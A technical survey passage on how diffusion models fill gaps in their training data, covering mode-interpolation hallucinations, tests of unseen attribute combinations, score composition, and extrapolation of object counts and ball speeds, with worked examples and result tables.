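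Classifier guidance can also make a diffusion model generate features absent from its training data. In a preliminary trial, Deschenaux and colleagues painted green patches over the lips in CelebA photographs and trained a guidance classifier on the edited images. With this guidance, a diffusion model trained without any examples of green lips generated faces with them, though the green was sometimes off-centre.

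### Samples in places that should stay empty

Half-smiles exist, so generating them is not an error. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) studies gaps that really are empty. Its simplest dataset was 50,000 numbers drawn from three narrow bell curves centred at 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. The value 1.5 is ten standard deviations from the nearest centre and practically never occurs. The researchers trained a diffusion model on these numbers, drew 100 million samples, and found a small share of them between the centres. They call this mode interpolation, where a mode is a separate region of high density, and the stray samples hallucinations.

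The share of stray samples fell with more training data and with more sampling steps. Stray samples between the second and third centres also became much rarer when the researchers moved the third centre from 3 to 4. In two dimensions, with 25 clusters on a square grid, stray samples appeared between nearest neighbours and hardly ever along the diagonals. Rotating the grid into a diamond rotated the pattern too.

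The next dataset had simple black-and-white images with three columns. The first column could hold a triangle, the second a square and the third a pentagon, each with probability one half, so no image contained the same shape twice. About 5 per cent of the trained model's outputs contained a repeated shape. These outputs were crisp, whereas averaging the pixels of two training images would give faint, overlapping shapes. Aithal and colleagues argue that the interpolation takes place in the network's internal representation. They plotted the activations of the U-Net's narrowest layer in two dimensions and found that the images with two squares lay between two groups of valid images. Such plots distort distances, so this evidence is only suggestive. An image with two squares could just as well count as feature blending.

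Aithal and colleagues also trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands against a white background. Some of its outputs had missing fingers, and others had six to eight. The researchers suggest mode interpolation as an explanation for the extra fingers that image generators often draw. This relies on an analogy with the shapes, because the true distribution of hands is unknown. A network that draws each part of a picture largely independently of the rest would make the same mistake.

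For the bell curves, Aithal and colleagues could compare the network with the true score. Between two clusters, the true denoiser switches abruptly from one to the other at low noise, while the network had learned a gentler slope. Suppose that the clusters are single points at −1 and 1 and that a sampling run is at 0.05 when the noise level is 0.1. The exact denoiser returns 0.9999, and the run reaches 0.98 by the time the noise level is 0.002. If the jump is replaced with a ramp, D(x) = x/0.9 for any x between −0.9 and 0.9, the denoiser returns 0.056. This is so close to the current point that the run barely moves, and it is still in the gap, at 0.08, when the noise level reaches 0.002. When they sampled with the true score instead of the network, they saw no stray samples.

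When a run ends in a gap, its estimate of the final image keeps changing in the late steps. Discarding the samples with the most variable estimates removed about 95 per cent of the stray samples in the artificial datasets and kept at least 95 per cent of the valid ones. For images of hands, the filter removed 80 per cent of the faulty ones and kept 81 per cent of the others.

### When a filled gap is an error

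Filling a gap between training examples is correct only if the data manifold continues through the gap. Generating brown hair between blond and black is correct, for example, while generating a sixth finger is an error. The training set alone doesn't show whether the manifold continues, because a range that a tester has deleted looks the same as one that is empty in the real world.

Suppose the true data lie on a circle of radius 1, the training set has n evenly spaced points on it, and a model fills each gap with a straight line between neighbours. The worst samples are the midpoints of these lines, at a distance of cos(180°/n) from the centre. With 36 training points this distance is 0.996, so even the worst samples are almost on the circle. With four points it is 0.71, so the midpoints are well inside the circle. If the data lie on two separate circles, any sample in the space between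 them is wrong, however many training points there are.

In theory, diffusion models can interpolate along the data manifold. In *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, Chen (2025) analysed training points spaced evenly along a line in a higher-dimensional space and found that smoothing the score can make samples fill the line between them. Networks trained on such data, or on simple curved shapes, produced a similar effect. Smoothing can therefore produce both valid new examples and false ones, and suppressing all interpolation would remove both.

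Triaridis, Graikos and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance*, try to suppress only false interpolations. They argue that intermediate skin tones in images of hands are valid, while intermediate finger positions can give the wrong number of fingers. At each sampling step, their method uses a classifier to find the most likely class for the current noisy image and pushes the sample towards that class. The classes have to be chosen so that anything between two of them is an error. For example, the classes are triangle, square and pentagon for images that should contain only one type of shape. The method sharpened the score along a direction that changed a shape's type and left it unchanged along a direction that changed a shape's position.

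| Dataset | Fall in false images, fixed class | Fall in false images, class updated at each step |
|---|---|---|
| One type of shape per image | 11% | 74% |
| Each shape at most once | −2% | 73% |
| Hands | 18% | 45% |

The minus sign marks a small increase. The good results on shapes depend on a person deciding in advance which gaps are empty. On hands, the only classes were palm or back, left or right, and the method still removed many faults that do not lie between those classes. Interpolation therefore only partly explains the faults in hands.

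### Why some runs stop halfway

Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, tested the smoothing explanation by varying the smoothness. With three bell curves on a line, a stronger penalty on large network weights gave a smoother score and more samples in the gaps, and so did a smaller training set. They also prove a lower bound on the model's density at a point a distance δ outside a dense region:

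density ≥ C exp(−Sδ − Lδ²/2)

C is the lowest density on the region's edge, S bounds the size of the score, and L is the greatest rate at which the score changes. When L is small, the gap must contain some density. The bound only sets a minimum density, so when L is large the gap can be empty but need not be. For images of hands, false images became more common as the error in the score grew, but the error explained less than half of the variation (R² = 0.44).

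Bhosale and colleagues reduced false images by up to about a quarter by adding a training penalty on scores that are too smooth. They class every output as a false image, a copy of a training example or a valid new image, so a method that produces fewer false images must produce more copies, more valid new images, or both. It is important to measure copying at the same time, because a sharper score can also be closer to the empirical score. *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (2025) also aims to reduce false images, using the score's second derivatives, which may indicate where between clusters the network's estimate is uncertain.

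Ashiq, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM*, argue that smoothing is not the whole cause. DDIM is a deterministic sampler that can use the same trained network as a DDPM. They assume the exact score for well-separated Gaussian clusters and prove that a deterministic run first approaches the line between the two nearest clusters and then moves along it. The midpoint of that line repels nearby runs only weakly, so a run that is very close to it late in sampling doesn't have time to reach either cluster. A stochastic sampler usually avoids this because its fresh noise knocks the run off the midpoint.

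In Ashiq and colleagues' experiment with 25 clusters, DDIM left more samples between clusters than the stochastic sampler did with the same network, and taking smaller steps didn't close the difference. Adding a few noisy steps at the end of a DDIM run reduced the number of stray samples. But with the exact score, as they acknowledge, both samplers have the same output distribution. Samples at the midpoint between clusters must then be about as rare as real data there, which agrees with Aithal and colleagues, who found none. Most of the stray samples probably come from errors in the learned score, which added noise partly corrects. A tester who finds samples in a gap should repeat the test with a stochastic sampler before attributing them to the network alone.

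### Where small networks stop

Zeno, Manor and colleagues (2025), in *When Diffusion Models Memorize*, show why a network might learn a ramp in the first place. They study networks with one hidden layer that fit their noisy training examples exactly while keeping the weights as small as possible. The training set consists of the origin and several points in mutually perpendicular directions. For a training point at distance 1 from the origin, the denoiser's output along that direction is

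- 0, if the input coordinate z is below ρ
- (z − ρ)/(1 − 2ρ), if z is between ρ and 1 − ρ
- 1, if z is above 1 − ρ

The network maps every noisy input within a radius ρ of an example back to that example, and ρ shrinks in proportion to the noise level. The output is flat near each example and changes linearly between these flat regions.

With ρ = 0.1, a run at z = 0.95 has an estimate of 1 and ends at that training value. A run at z = 0.6 has an estimate of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. As the noise falls, the point moves towards 0.625 while the ramp widens. These two changes cancel, so the estimate stays the same and the run ends at 0.625, inside the gap.

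Each direction behaves independently, so sampling also produces new combinations of training points. Suppose the training points are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). A run can end on any of them, on an edge of the unit square, or at (1, 1), the sum of two training points. With more training points, the square becomes a higher-dimensional box whose corners are all the possible sums. Zeno and colleagues prove that a run whose nearest point on the box is a corner ends at that corner. Other runs reach a corner if sampling starts at a high enough noise level, and otherwise stop elsewhere on the boundary of the box.

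The researchers tested this by training networks on perpendicular points in 30 dimensions. At a low noise level, 429 of the 435 sums of two training points were stable endpoints, as were 3,390 sums of three. In full sampling runs, training points were the most common endpoint, but many runs ended at sums or elsewhere on the boundary. With fewer training points, more runs ended on them. When the networks were trained with an ordinary method, they produced sums only if it included a penalty on large weights.

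Zeno and colleagues regard the boundary of the box as an implicit data manifold because the network samples from it, even though nobody assumed that the data came from there. Whether a sum is a valid new example therefore depends on the source of the data. Adding the pixels of two photographs gives a double exposure, though the researchers suggest that sums in the deeper layers of a large network could combine objects instead. Their proofs assume that the network fits every noisy input in a full ball around each example, which takes far more noisy copies than ordinary training provides.

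### Conditions absent from training

A model that takes a condition, such as a caption or a low-resolution picture, also has gaps between the conditions in its training set. Training adds noise to the image but not to the condition, so the loss does not constrain the model at conditions absent from the training set. The exact solution is undefined there, and the network's behaviour depends entirely on its architecture and training.

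Kim and Lee (2026), in *Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features*, tested such conditions by training U-Nets on 32,768 grey CelebA faces of 32 by 32 pixels. The condition was a noisy version of the face or a version reduced to 8 by 8, 4 by 4 or 2 by 2 pixels, and no two training faces shared a condition. Given a training condition, wide networks copied the training face when the conditions were detailed. Given new conditions, the networks produced samples that matched the condition, and fewer than 0.2 per cent of samples were copies by the ratio rule in all settings but one. But samples from the same 8-by-8 condition were nearly identical whatever the starting noise, although many different faces fit the same coarse picture. Samples from wider networks were closer to the original face on average and less varied, which Kim and Lee call malign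 generalisation.

They explain the loss of variety with a simpler network whose first layer is random and fixed. For a training condition, the correct output is the same face for every draw of noise, so the network can reduce its loss by ignoring the noisy image. In the limit of infinite width, it also ignores the noisy image for new conditions and predicts only the average image for each condition.

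The 2-by-2 condition was the exception to the low copy rate. At the largest network width, 1.9 per cent of samples for new conditions were copies, against 4.5 per cent for training conditions. A new condition with only four numbers probably has a close neighbour among the 32,768 training conditions. A held-out-band test with a single number as the condition has the same problem at the edges of the band, so a tester should remove a wide band and score its middle.

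The experiment also shows that one sample per condition is not enough, because that sample could be new, realistic and faithful to the condition even if every other sample looked the same. The tester should generate several samples from different noise at each missing value and compare their spread with that of real examples from the deleted band. Kim and Lee fed the condition to the network as an extra image channel. They leave open whether variety also collapses when a condition enters through attention layers, as captions do in many text-to-image models.

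## Testing combinations never seen together

A condition can be missing from the training set even though all its parts are there. For example, a model may have trained on red circles, blue circles and red triangles but never on a blue triangle. Asking it for a blue triangle tests compositional generalisation, the ability to combine attributes that the model has seen only separately. The fish with both stripes and spots is another such combination. The test has six steps.

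1. List the attributes and their possible values, such as shape, colour and size.
2. Choose which combinations to train on, so that every value appears at least once.
3. Hold out all examples of the other combinations.
4. Train the model with the attribute values as conditions, then request the held-out combinations.
5. Use classifiers to score each attribute of each output separately.
6. Score the attributes jointly, counting an output as correct only if all of them are right.

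A test needs a score for each attribute and a score for the whole combination. If a model gets shape, colour and size right 80 per cent of the time each, all three could be right in anything from 40 to 80 per cent of outputs. The separate scores show which attribute causes the failures. If the model can't be told which combination to generate, a tester can only count the new combinations that appear, as Zhao and colleagues did for GANs and VAEs.

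The classifiers need real examples of the held-out combinations, although the generator must never see them. A colour classifier that has never seen a blue triangle could fail on one for the same reason as the generator. Even a good classifier can label an attribute correctly in a broken image. Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, checked their classifiers by shuffling patches of real test images. At the mildest setting, colour was still classified correctly in 99.6 per cent of images, but all three attributes were correct in only 18.5 per cent.

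### Three attributes and four training combinations

Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, used small images of circles with three attributes: background (light or dark), colour (blue or red) and size (large or small). They coded the two values of each attribute as 0 and 1, which gives each of the eight combinations a three-digit label. They trained a diffusion model on 50,000 images of each of the combinations 000, 001, 010 and 100, in which at most one attribute is 1. They then requested the other four combinations, 011, 101, 110 and 111, and the model generated clear images with the right attributes for all of them.

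This success needs an explanation, because the training data do not determine what the model should draw for the other labels. Suppose a 1 in the second position means red. The table compares two rules for the colour of the circle.

| Label | In training set | Rule A: red if the second digit is 1 | Rule B: red if the second digit is 1 and the first is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | yes | blue | blue |
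| 001 | yes | blue | blue |
| 010 | yes | red | red |
| 100 | yes | blue | blue |
| 011 | no | red | red |
| 101 | no | blue | blue |
| 110 | no | red | blue |
| 111 | no | red | blue |

The rules agree on every training image and disagree on two of the missing labels. If a, b and c are the three digits and 1 means red, rule A is b and rule B is b − ab. The product ab is zero for every training label, so the training data don't determine its coefficient, and the same holds for ac, bc and abc. If each of the four missing labels could lead to any of the eight kinds of picture, there would be 8⁴ = 4,096 ways to complete the rule, and only one gives the intended pictures. A preference for small coefficients produces that one by setting the coefficients of all these products to zero.

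Ge and colleagues propose that trained networks have a preference of this kind. To test this, they replaced the diffusion model with a small network trained to return its input, a list of three numbers. They trained it on 400 points scattered around the four training labels, and it also returned its input correctly near the other four. They then trained other networks on the same kind of data plus 400 points near the missing labels that were deliberately given wrong outputs. These networks also fitted the data around the original labels, but the sum of their squared weights and biases was consistently larger than the first network's.

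The experiment shows that wrong rules require larger weights in this small network, though the rivals also had twice as many points to fit. The researchers did not compare weights in the diffusion model, so the experiment does not show that it found the right rule for that reason. Ge and colleagues prove that an estimator that penalises complexity finds the true rule if that rule is simpler than every rival by a fixed margin. The estimator's error shrinks roughly as 1/n for n examples. The condition holds when attributes vary freely, but if the source never produces red circles on dark backgrounds, the simplest rule gives the wrong answer.

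### The order in which a model learns combinations

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues used a similar design earlier, in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023). Each image showed a circle or triangle, red or blue, large or small, and they trained a U-Net on 5,000 images from four of the eight combinations. They defined the distance of a missing combination as the number of attributes in which it differs from the nearest training combination.

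The model learned the training combinations first, then those at distance one, and finally the one at distance two. It drew roughly the right shapes and sizes by the fourth pass through the data, but up to the tenth it made most objects red, the colour of most training objects. It began to draw blue correctly at distance one around the twentieth pass, and at distance two around the fortieth, where the improvement was sudden.

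Okawa and colleagues attribute the suddenness to the joint score, which multiplies the classifiers' probabilities for the three attributes. If shape and size are always right and colour is always wrong, the three probabilities average 0.67 but their product is 0. The score for a small blue triangle therefore stayed low until the model learned to change colour, despite steady progress on the other attributes.

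They also give a simple formula. Suppose a model needs n separate abilities and has a probability p of learning each one at any training step. The probability that it has learned all of them after t steps is

P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

With p = 0.05, the probability of having a particular ability is 40 per cent after 10 steps and 90 per cent after 45. The probability of having all three rises from 6 to 73 per cent over the same period. The joint probability reaches 90 per cent after 45 steps for one ability, 58 for two and 66 for three, so each extra ability adds less delay than the one before. The formula assumes that the model learns the abilities independently and never forgets them. Some of the suddenness comes from the choice of score, because the average rose more smoothly than the product. But the colour score also rose late, so the model itself did change.

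In other experiments, the results depended heavily on the training combinations. In one, the model learned to change colour after about ten images of a large blue circle, but learned to change shape only once the number of relevant images passed a threshold. In another, the training labels were 000, 001, 100 and 111, so the second digit was 1 only for 111, which showed small blue triangles. The model then drew small triangles for 010 and 011, although a first digit of 0 meant a circle. The simplest rule a person would think of, "a triangle if the first digit is 1", fits all four training labels, but the model behaved as if a 1 in either of the first two digits meant a triangle. A preference for simple rules therefore does not guarantee that a model learns the intended one.

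Further training did not correct the error. When Okawa and colleagues added images of 101, the model still drew triangles for 010 and 011. When they added images of 010 or 011, it lost abilities it had learned. On CelebA photographs, with gender, smiling and hair colour as attributes, learning mostly followed the same order, but one missing combination overtook the training combinations. The researchers attribute this to the data containing more women than men.

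*How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained* (2025) finds a related order of learning in diffusion models trained on data generated by simple grammar rules. The models first learned local patterns, comparable to short phrases, and needed more data to make whole outputs coherent.

### Continuous and discrete models

Farid and colleagues asked whether diffusion itself helps a model generate new combinations. They compared DiT, a diffusion model built on a transformer, with MaskGIT, which represents an image as a grid of tokens from a fixed codebook. MaskGIT learns to predict hidden tokens by assigning a probability to each codebook entry. They trained both models on four of the eight combinations of shape, colour and size, and scored all three attributes jointly. The conditions were given as exact attribute values, full captions, or captions with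 some attributes left out.

| Model | Conditions | Training combinations | One attribute changed | Two attributes changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | Exact values | 97.3% | 99.0% | 96.9% |
| DiT | Captions | 74.2% | 71.4% | 48.4% |
| DiT | Partial captions | 76.6% | 62.5% | 1.6% |
| MaskGIT | Exact values | 85.6% | 52.4% | 0.7% |
| MaskGIT | Captions | 84.1% | 52.0% | 1.6% |
| MaskGIT | Partial captions | 85.2% | 19.9% | 0.3% |

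Choosing each attribute at random would give a joint score of 12.5 per cent. MaskGIT scored far lower, at 0.7 per cent, so it consistently drew some other combination.

Farid and colleagues varied the differences between DiT and MaskGIT one at a time. Compressing images with a codebook did not harm DiT. Hiding parts of the image did not explain MaskGIT's failure either, since a model that predicted the hidden parts by diffusion still produced new combinations. The largest improvement came from replacing MaskGIT's codebook probabilities with a prediction of continuous values, even without diffusion. In token-by-token generation, the continuous version scored 46.9 per cent with two attributes changed and the discrete version 6.2 per cent. Changing MaskGIT's learning rate, depth, batch size and training length did not fix the failure.

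The advantage therefore seems to come from continuous targets rather than from denoising itself. Farid and colleagues speculate that smooth errors make it easier for a network to keep attributes separate internally. Adding a continuous target for MaskGIT's internal features recovered part of the lost ability.

The gap also appeared in rendered scenes with ten object colours, three shapes and eight sizes. DiT scored 100 per cent throughout, while MaskGIT fell to 30 per cent on the combinations furthest from the training set. On CelebA, the researchers generated 100 faces with an unseen combination and checked whether the most similar real face had the same combination. It did for 27 of DiT's faces and 21 of MaskGIT's, a difference of about one standard error. DiT had a clearer advantage in FID on the unseen combinations, at 119 against 162.

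### What incomplete conditions do

The caption rows in the table show that a diffusion model can lose most of its ability to generate new combinations when the conditions are vague. A caption can be imprecise, as when "large" covers many sizes, or incomplete, as when "a small circle" omits the colour. To test these separately, Farid and colleagues first replaced exact values with two-way labels, which made success on new combinations less stable. They then kept exact values but omitted each attribute's value 10 per cent of the time during training. The model then typically failed on new combinations, even though it was given every value when generating the images. Making both changes caused the most failures.

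When a value is missing, the network has to work out from the image which feature varies and how it relates to the others. Farid and colleagues note that large, varied datasets may make this possible, so these small experiments do not show that web-trained models must fail. But such models learn from incomplete captions, so we can learn little about them from a perfect score with exact labels.

The number of missing combinations matters too. In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier successes mostly involved single objects with continuously varying attributes, which cover the possible combinations densely. They rendered scenes with a sphere and a cube, each in one of ten colours, which gave a grid of 100 colour pairs. They removed up to eight of the grid's ten diagonals, so every colour still appeared on both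 objects. Similar grids paired colour with the number of spheres, from one to ten, or with the position of one sphere relative to another.

Accuracy on missing pairs fell as the researchers removed more of them, and rose as the training set grew from 10,000 to 100,000 images. Assigning colours to objects was the most robust ability, followed by counting and then spatial position. With half the pairs missing, wrong colours were usually close to the right one, such as red or blue for purple, and wrong counts were usually off by one. Wrong positions showed no clear pattern. Accuracy on training pairs stayed high for colours and positions, so a test without held-out pairs would not have revealed the problem.

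### Adding the scores of separate models

A tester can also combine models that have each learned one part. Suppose one diffusion model has learned photographs of a particular dog and another has learned oil paintings. Adding their scores during sampling can produce oil paintings of the dog, though neither model saw one. The usual formula also needs a third model for the background:

combined score = s_b + (s₁ − s_b) + (s₂ − s_b)

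Here s₁ and s₂ are the scores of the two models and s_b is the score of the background. Each bracket is the change that one model makes to the background score.

A picture with two pixels shows why the background matters. In the background model, both pixels vary around 0 with variance 1. Model 1 moves the average of the left pixel to 5 and leaves the right one alone, and model 2 does the reverse. Without noise, the scores at a point (x₁, x₂) are

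- background: (−x₁, −x₂)
- model 1: (5 − x₁, −x₂)
- model 2: (−x₁, 5 − x₂)

The formula gives (5 − x₁, 5 − x₂), the score of pictures in which both pixels vary around 5, as intended. Simply adding the scores of models 1 and 2 gives (5 − 2x₁, 5 − 2x₂), which leads to pictures in which both pixels vary around 2.5, so both changes appear at half strength.

Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*, define what a correct result is. For each model, the user chooses a function that extracts the aspect to keep, such as the subject or the style. The result is a projective composition if each extracted aspect has the same distribution as in the model that supplied it. Combined scores provably achieve this if the pixels divide into separate groups, one for each model and one for the rest, such that

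- each model matches the background outside its own group,
- each model's own group is independent of its other pixels, and
- all the groups are independent of one another in the background.

Diffusion adds noise to each pixel independently, so the separation holds at all noise levels and ordinary sampling gives the right result. The two-pixel example satisfies all three conditions.

Many users choose a general model, trained on all kinds of images, as the background, which can break the conditions. If every training image contains one object, the combined distribution gives zero probability to a picture with two, because neither source model produces such pictures. In rendered scenes, Bradley and colleagues combined several single-object models using an empty background, but a general background often produced no objects. A general background works better when training images already contain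 many varied objects.

Style might occupy its own group of features even though it does not occupy its own group of pixels. Bradley and colleagues prove that if any invertible mapping from images to features satisfies the conditions, the combined distribution is correct, even if the mapping is unknown. Ordinary diffusion sampling may still fail to reach that distribution, because noise added to pixels can mix the features. Their guarantee that sampling succeeds covers only mappings that amount to a rotation or reflection. In their experiments, yellow objects combined successfully with blue, cyan and magenta ones but not with brown, grey, green or red. In the successful cases, the two colours differed from the grey background in different colour channels.

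Prompts behave similarly. With SDXL, a large text-to-image model, adding the scores for "photo of a dog" and "photo, with red hat" worked, but adding those for a dog and a horse gave strange results because both prompts determine the subject. All of this assumes that the scores are accurate. Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026) find in *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* that errors in the learned scores can matter most when the desired combination is rare under every source model.

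### Searching inside a trained model

A model might represent an unseen combination even if no label makes the model generate it. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) starts with one image of an unseen combination. The method adds noise to the image and repeatedly moves it in the direction of the model's score until it reaches a peak of the noised density, where the score is zero and the denoiser returns the point unchanged. Peaks resemble individual examples at low noise and whole classes at higher noise. The method selects several peaks that together match the image well, represents each as a Gaussian, multiplies the Gaussians, and uses the score of the product to guide sampling.

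One dataset had ten digits in four colours on four background colours. The researchers trained the model on 120 of the 160 combinations and tested it on the other 40. They compared its outputs with real images of the same unseen combination, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

| Method | F1, coloured digits | F1, CelebA faces |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest training combination | 6.5% | 1.5% |
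| Blend of the three nearest | 5.3% | 1.0% |
| Starting image plus random variation | 0.0% | 20.2% |
| Combined peaks | 63.0% | 15.6% |
| Combined peaks, then further training | 76.3% | 24.7% |

The last row uses images generated by the method to train a small add-on to the model. For digits, the learned score clearly contains more information about the new combinations than the nearest training labels do. The evidence is much weaker for faces, which had 51 training and 23 unseen combinations of 14 attributes, because just varying the starting image did better than the combined peaks. In both cases the starting image already shows the desired combination, so the method tests whether a model can represent that combination, not whether it would generate it unaided.

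### Signs of failure

One way a model can fail on a new combination is by dropping part of the request. In *TILT*, Dutta, Chen and colleagues (2026) prompted SDXL for an animal and an object together, and many images clearly showed only one of them. Jeong and colleagues' model often drew a single object when the scene called for an unseen pair. A tester can detect this by comparing how well the model denoises the finished image given the full prompt with how well it does given each part alone. If the model denoises an image meant to show a dog and a chair better given "a dog" than given the full prompt, the chair is probably missing. Dutta and colleagues use this comparison to steer sampling towards images that contain both.

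A model may also include every attribute but attach one to the wrong object. If a prompt asks for a red cube and a blue sphere, the model may draw a blue cube and a red sphere. A classifier that checks only whether each colour and shape appears somewhere in the image would accept this picture, so the tester has to score the colour of each object separately. In Farid and colleagues' videos of a large red cube, a combination missing from the training set, MaskGIT generated the right colours but struggled to assign them to the right shapes.

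Finally, the model may return the nearest training combination. When Farid and colleagues trained DiT with incomplete conditions, it often drew a large red triangle instead of a large blue one. Such an image has two of the three attributes right, looks realistic and can score well for quality. Testers should therefore record which combination each wrong output shows, as Farid and colleagues did with driving videos. Their training data included left turns by day and right turns at night, but no left turns at night. Given the opening frames of a left turn at night, MaskGIT produced videos whose closest real match was a right turn at night 56 per cent of the time and a left turn at night 14 per cent of the time. For the diffusion model, the figures were 34 and 43 per cent.

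## Testing values beyond the training range

A held-out combination contains only values that appear in the training set. To test for extrapolation, a tester withholds values instead, by capping one quantity:

1. Choose a quantity that can be measured in an output, such as a count, a size or a speed.
2. Train only on examples in which this quantity stays below a cap.
3. Request values above the cap. If the model takes no conditions, look for outputs above it.
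4. Measure the quantity in each output, and run the same measurement on real examples to learn its error.
5. Compare the result with the value given by the rule that generated the data, and with the nearest value in the training set.

Suppose the cap is 4 and the tester requests 6. An output of 6 follows the rule, and an output of 4 matches the nearest training case. An output of 4.5 is a quarter of the way from the cap to the request. A tester who recorded only the size of the error, 1.5, could not distinguish it from an output of 7.5, which overshoots the request.

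A value above the cap shows extrapolation only if it is also correct and comes from the model. The models that Zhao and colleagues trained on pictures of six dots sometimes drew nine, which is outside the range but wrong. In Deschenaux and colleagues' trial, the green lips came from the guidance classifier rather than the model.

### More objects than any training image

Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, capped the number of objects in rendered training scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. The training set had 500,000 images for each permitted number of objects. Bradley trained the same U-Net with three kinds of location label. The first was a 16-by-16 grid laid over the image, with the number of objects in each cell. The second used the same grid but marked only one object, chosen at random. The third listed the coordinates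 of all the objects, placed in random order in ten slots.

Bradley then requested more locations than any training image had. A classifier counted the objects in 1,024 images per setting. A model passed at a given number if at least half of its images had that many objects and at least 90 per cent were missing no more than two. The table shows the highest number up to which each model passed.

| Labels | Trained on 1 object | Trained on 1–3 objects | Trained on 1–5 objects |
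|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, every object marked | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| Grid, one object marked | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| List of every object | 1 | 3 | 6 |

With the fully marked grid, the model went from three objects to seven. When Bradley requested seven, 79 per cent of the images had exactly seven objects and 20 per cent had six. The classifier could count only to ten, so the 10 in the table may understate the limit. The 6 for the list overstates it, because only 40 per cent of those images had six or more objects. The model trained on single objects always drew one, even when Bradley requested none.

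All the models in a column learned from the same images, so the difference comes from the labels. With the partly marked grid, a training image could contain three objects but never more than one marked location, so a request for two locations was already outside the training range.

### Scores that depend only on nearby labels

Bradley attributes the success to how the network estimates the score. Its estimate at each pixel can depend on all the other pixels and labels, or only on nearby ones. If it depends only on nearby ones, the network can treat a scene with seven well-separated objects as seven familiar one-object problems, without using the total number of objects.

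Bradley proves that the score has this form exactly when the pixels divide into independent groups, each controlled by at most one label. This is the condition for combining separate models correctly, applied to a single model. Rendered scenes satisfy it only approximately, because objects can overlap and cast shadows on each other. But the approximation improves at higher noise levels, where the layout of a picture emerges.

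Bradley measured the dependence on labels by removing one label at a time and recording how much the estimate changed at a given pixel. At high noise, the response at each location in the model with the fully marked grid depended almost entirely on that location's own label. The other two models either did not respond to the labels there or responded to distant ones, and the model with the list also depended on distant pixels. Across seven models, each saved at three stages of training, those with more local responses to labels also went further beyond their training range.

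This correlation could have another cause, so Bradley also forced a failing model to be local. The new network denoised the image in windows of 40 by 40 pixels, about a tenth of the area of the 128-by-128 image, and received only the labels inside each window and the window's position. It kept the central 8-by-8 square of each result and assembled the picture from these squares. The training images and labels were the same as for the partly marked grid.

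With one to three objects in each training image, the limit rose from 2 to 9. With only one object in each, it rose from 1 to 5, though some objects merged. When Bradley enlarged the window to cover the whole image, the model failed again, so training on windows was not enough by itself. The same change raised the limit for the list from 3 to 9, but only 43 per cent of the images had nine or more objects. That model also placed objects inaccurately, even when the number of objects was within the training range.

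The intervention is good evidence that locality can cause extrapolation in count when objects are nearly independent. It also shows that a network with small windows cannot learn a rule such as "at most five objects". The network would still draw seven on request, because no window shows the total.

Colours have no location, so a model that takes colours as labels would need a similar separation in its internal features. Bradley trained one on scenes with up to five objects and requested up to eight colours. It reached seven, but by a looser standard that required only a quarter of 64 images to show the full number. In SDXL, each word in a prompt had nearly the same influence everywhere in the image, and the model rarely placed a horse, a dog and a cat where the prompt asked for them. Locality can also explain new images in models without such labels, but the question there is where it comes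 from.

### Speeds outside the training range

Videos of motion allow a strict version of this test because a physical law determines the correct continuation. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained diffusion transformers on simulated videos in which a ball moved at constant speed, two balls collided, or a ball fell along a curve. The model received the first three frames, which are enough to determine the speeds, and generated the other 29. The researchers measured the balls' velocities in the generated frames. The same measurement on the simulator's own videos had an error of 0.010, the lowest a model could be expected to reach.

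They also tested new combinations, using scenes in which four of eight kinds of object fall and collide. They held out ten of the 70 possible combinations, and people judged whether the generated videos looked physically plausible.

| Test | Measure | Less data | More data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed, inside the training range | Velocity error | 0.022 (30,000 videos) | 0.012 (3 million videos) |
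| Constant speed, outside the training range | Velocity error | 0.433 (30,000 videos) | 0.427 (3 million videos) |
| New combinations of objects | Implausible videos | 67% (6 training combinations) | 10% (60 training combinations) |

The networks also differ in size within the first two rows, from 22 million to 310 million weights. Neither more data nor more weights reliably reduced the error outside the training range. One network with 90 million weights had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 when trained on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos. For new combinations, the number of videos grew along with the number of combinations, so the experiment does not show which of the two helped. Network size also mattered for new combinations, since 24 per cent of the videos from a smaller network trained on all 60 combinations were implausible.

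Kang and colleagues argue that the models imitate the closest training case. They trained a model on balls moving to the right at speeds between 2.5 and 4, then gave it the opening frames of slower balls. The generated balls sped up towards the training range. When the training set also contained mirrored videos, a slow ball sometimes reversed direction after the opening frames. The researchers suggest that a mirrored video was the closest match. But a ball moving right at 1 is closer in velocity to one moving right at 2.5 than to any training ball moving left, so the match must have depended on something else, such as position.

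Other tests show which features determined the match. After training on red balls and blue squares, a model turned blue balls into blue squares and red squares into red balls in all 1,400 cases. Similar comparisons showed that colour took priority, followed by size, velocity and shape.

The failure depends on where the missing values lie. When the training speeds covered only 1 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4, balls that started at speeds in between drifted towards one range or the other. With a narrower gap, the model mostly continued their motion correctly. For collisions, the researchers removed square blocks from the range of the two balls' starting speeds. Errors were small in blocks surrounded by training data and large outside the convex hull, the smallest region that contains all the training points and every straight line between them.

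### Later work on video models

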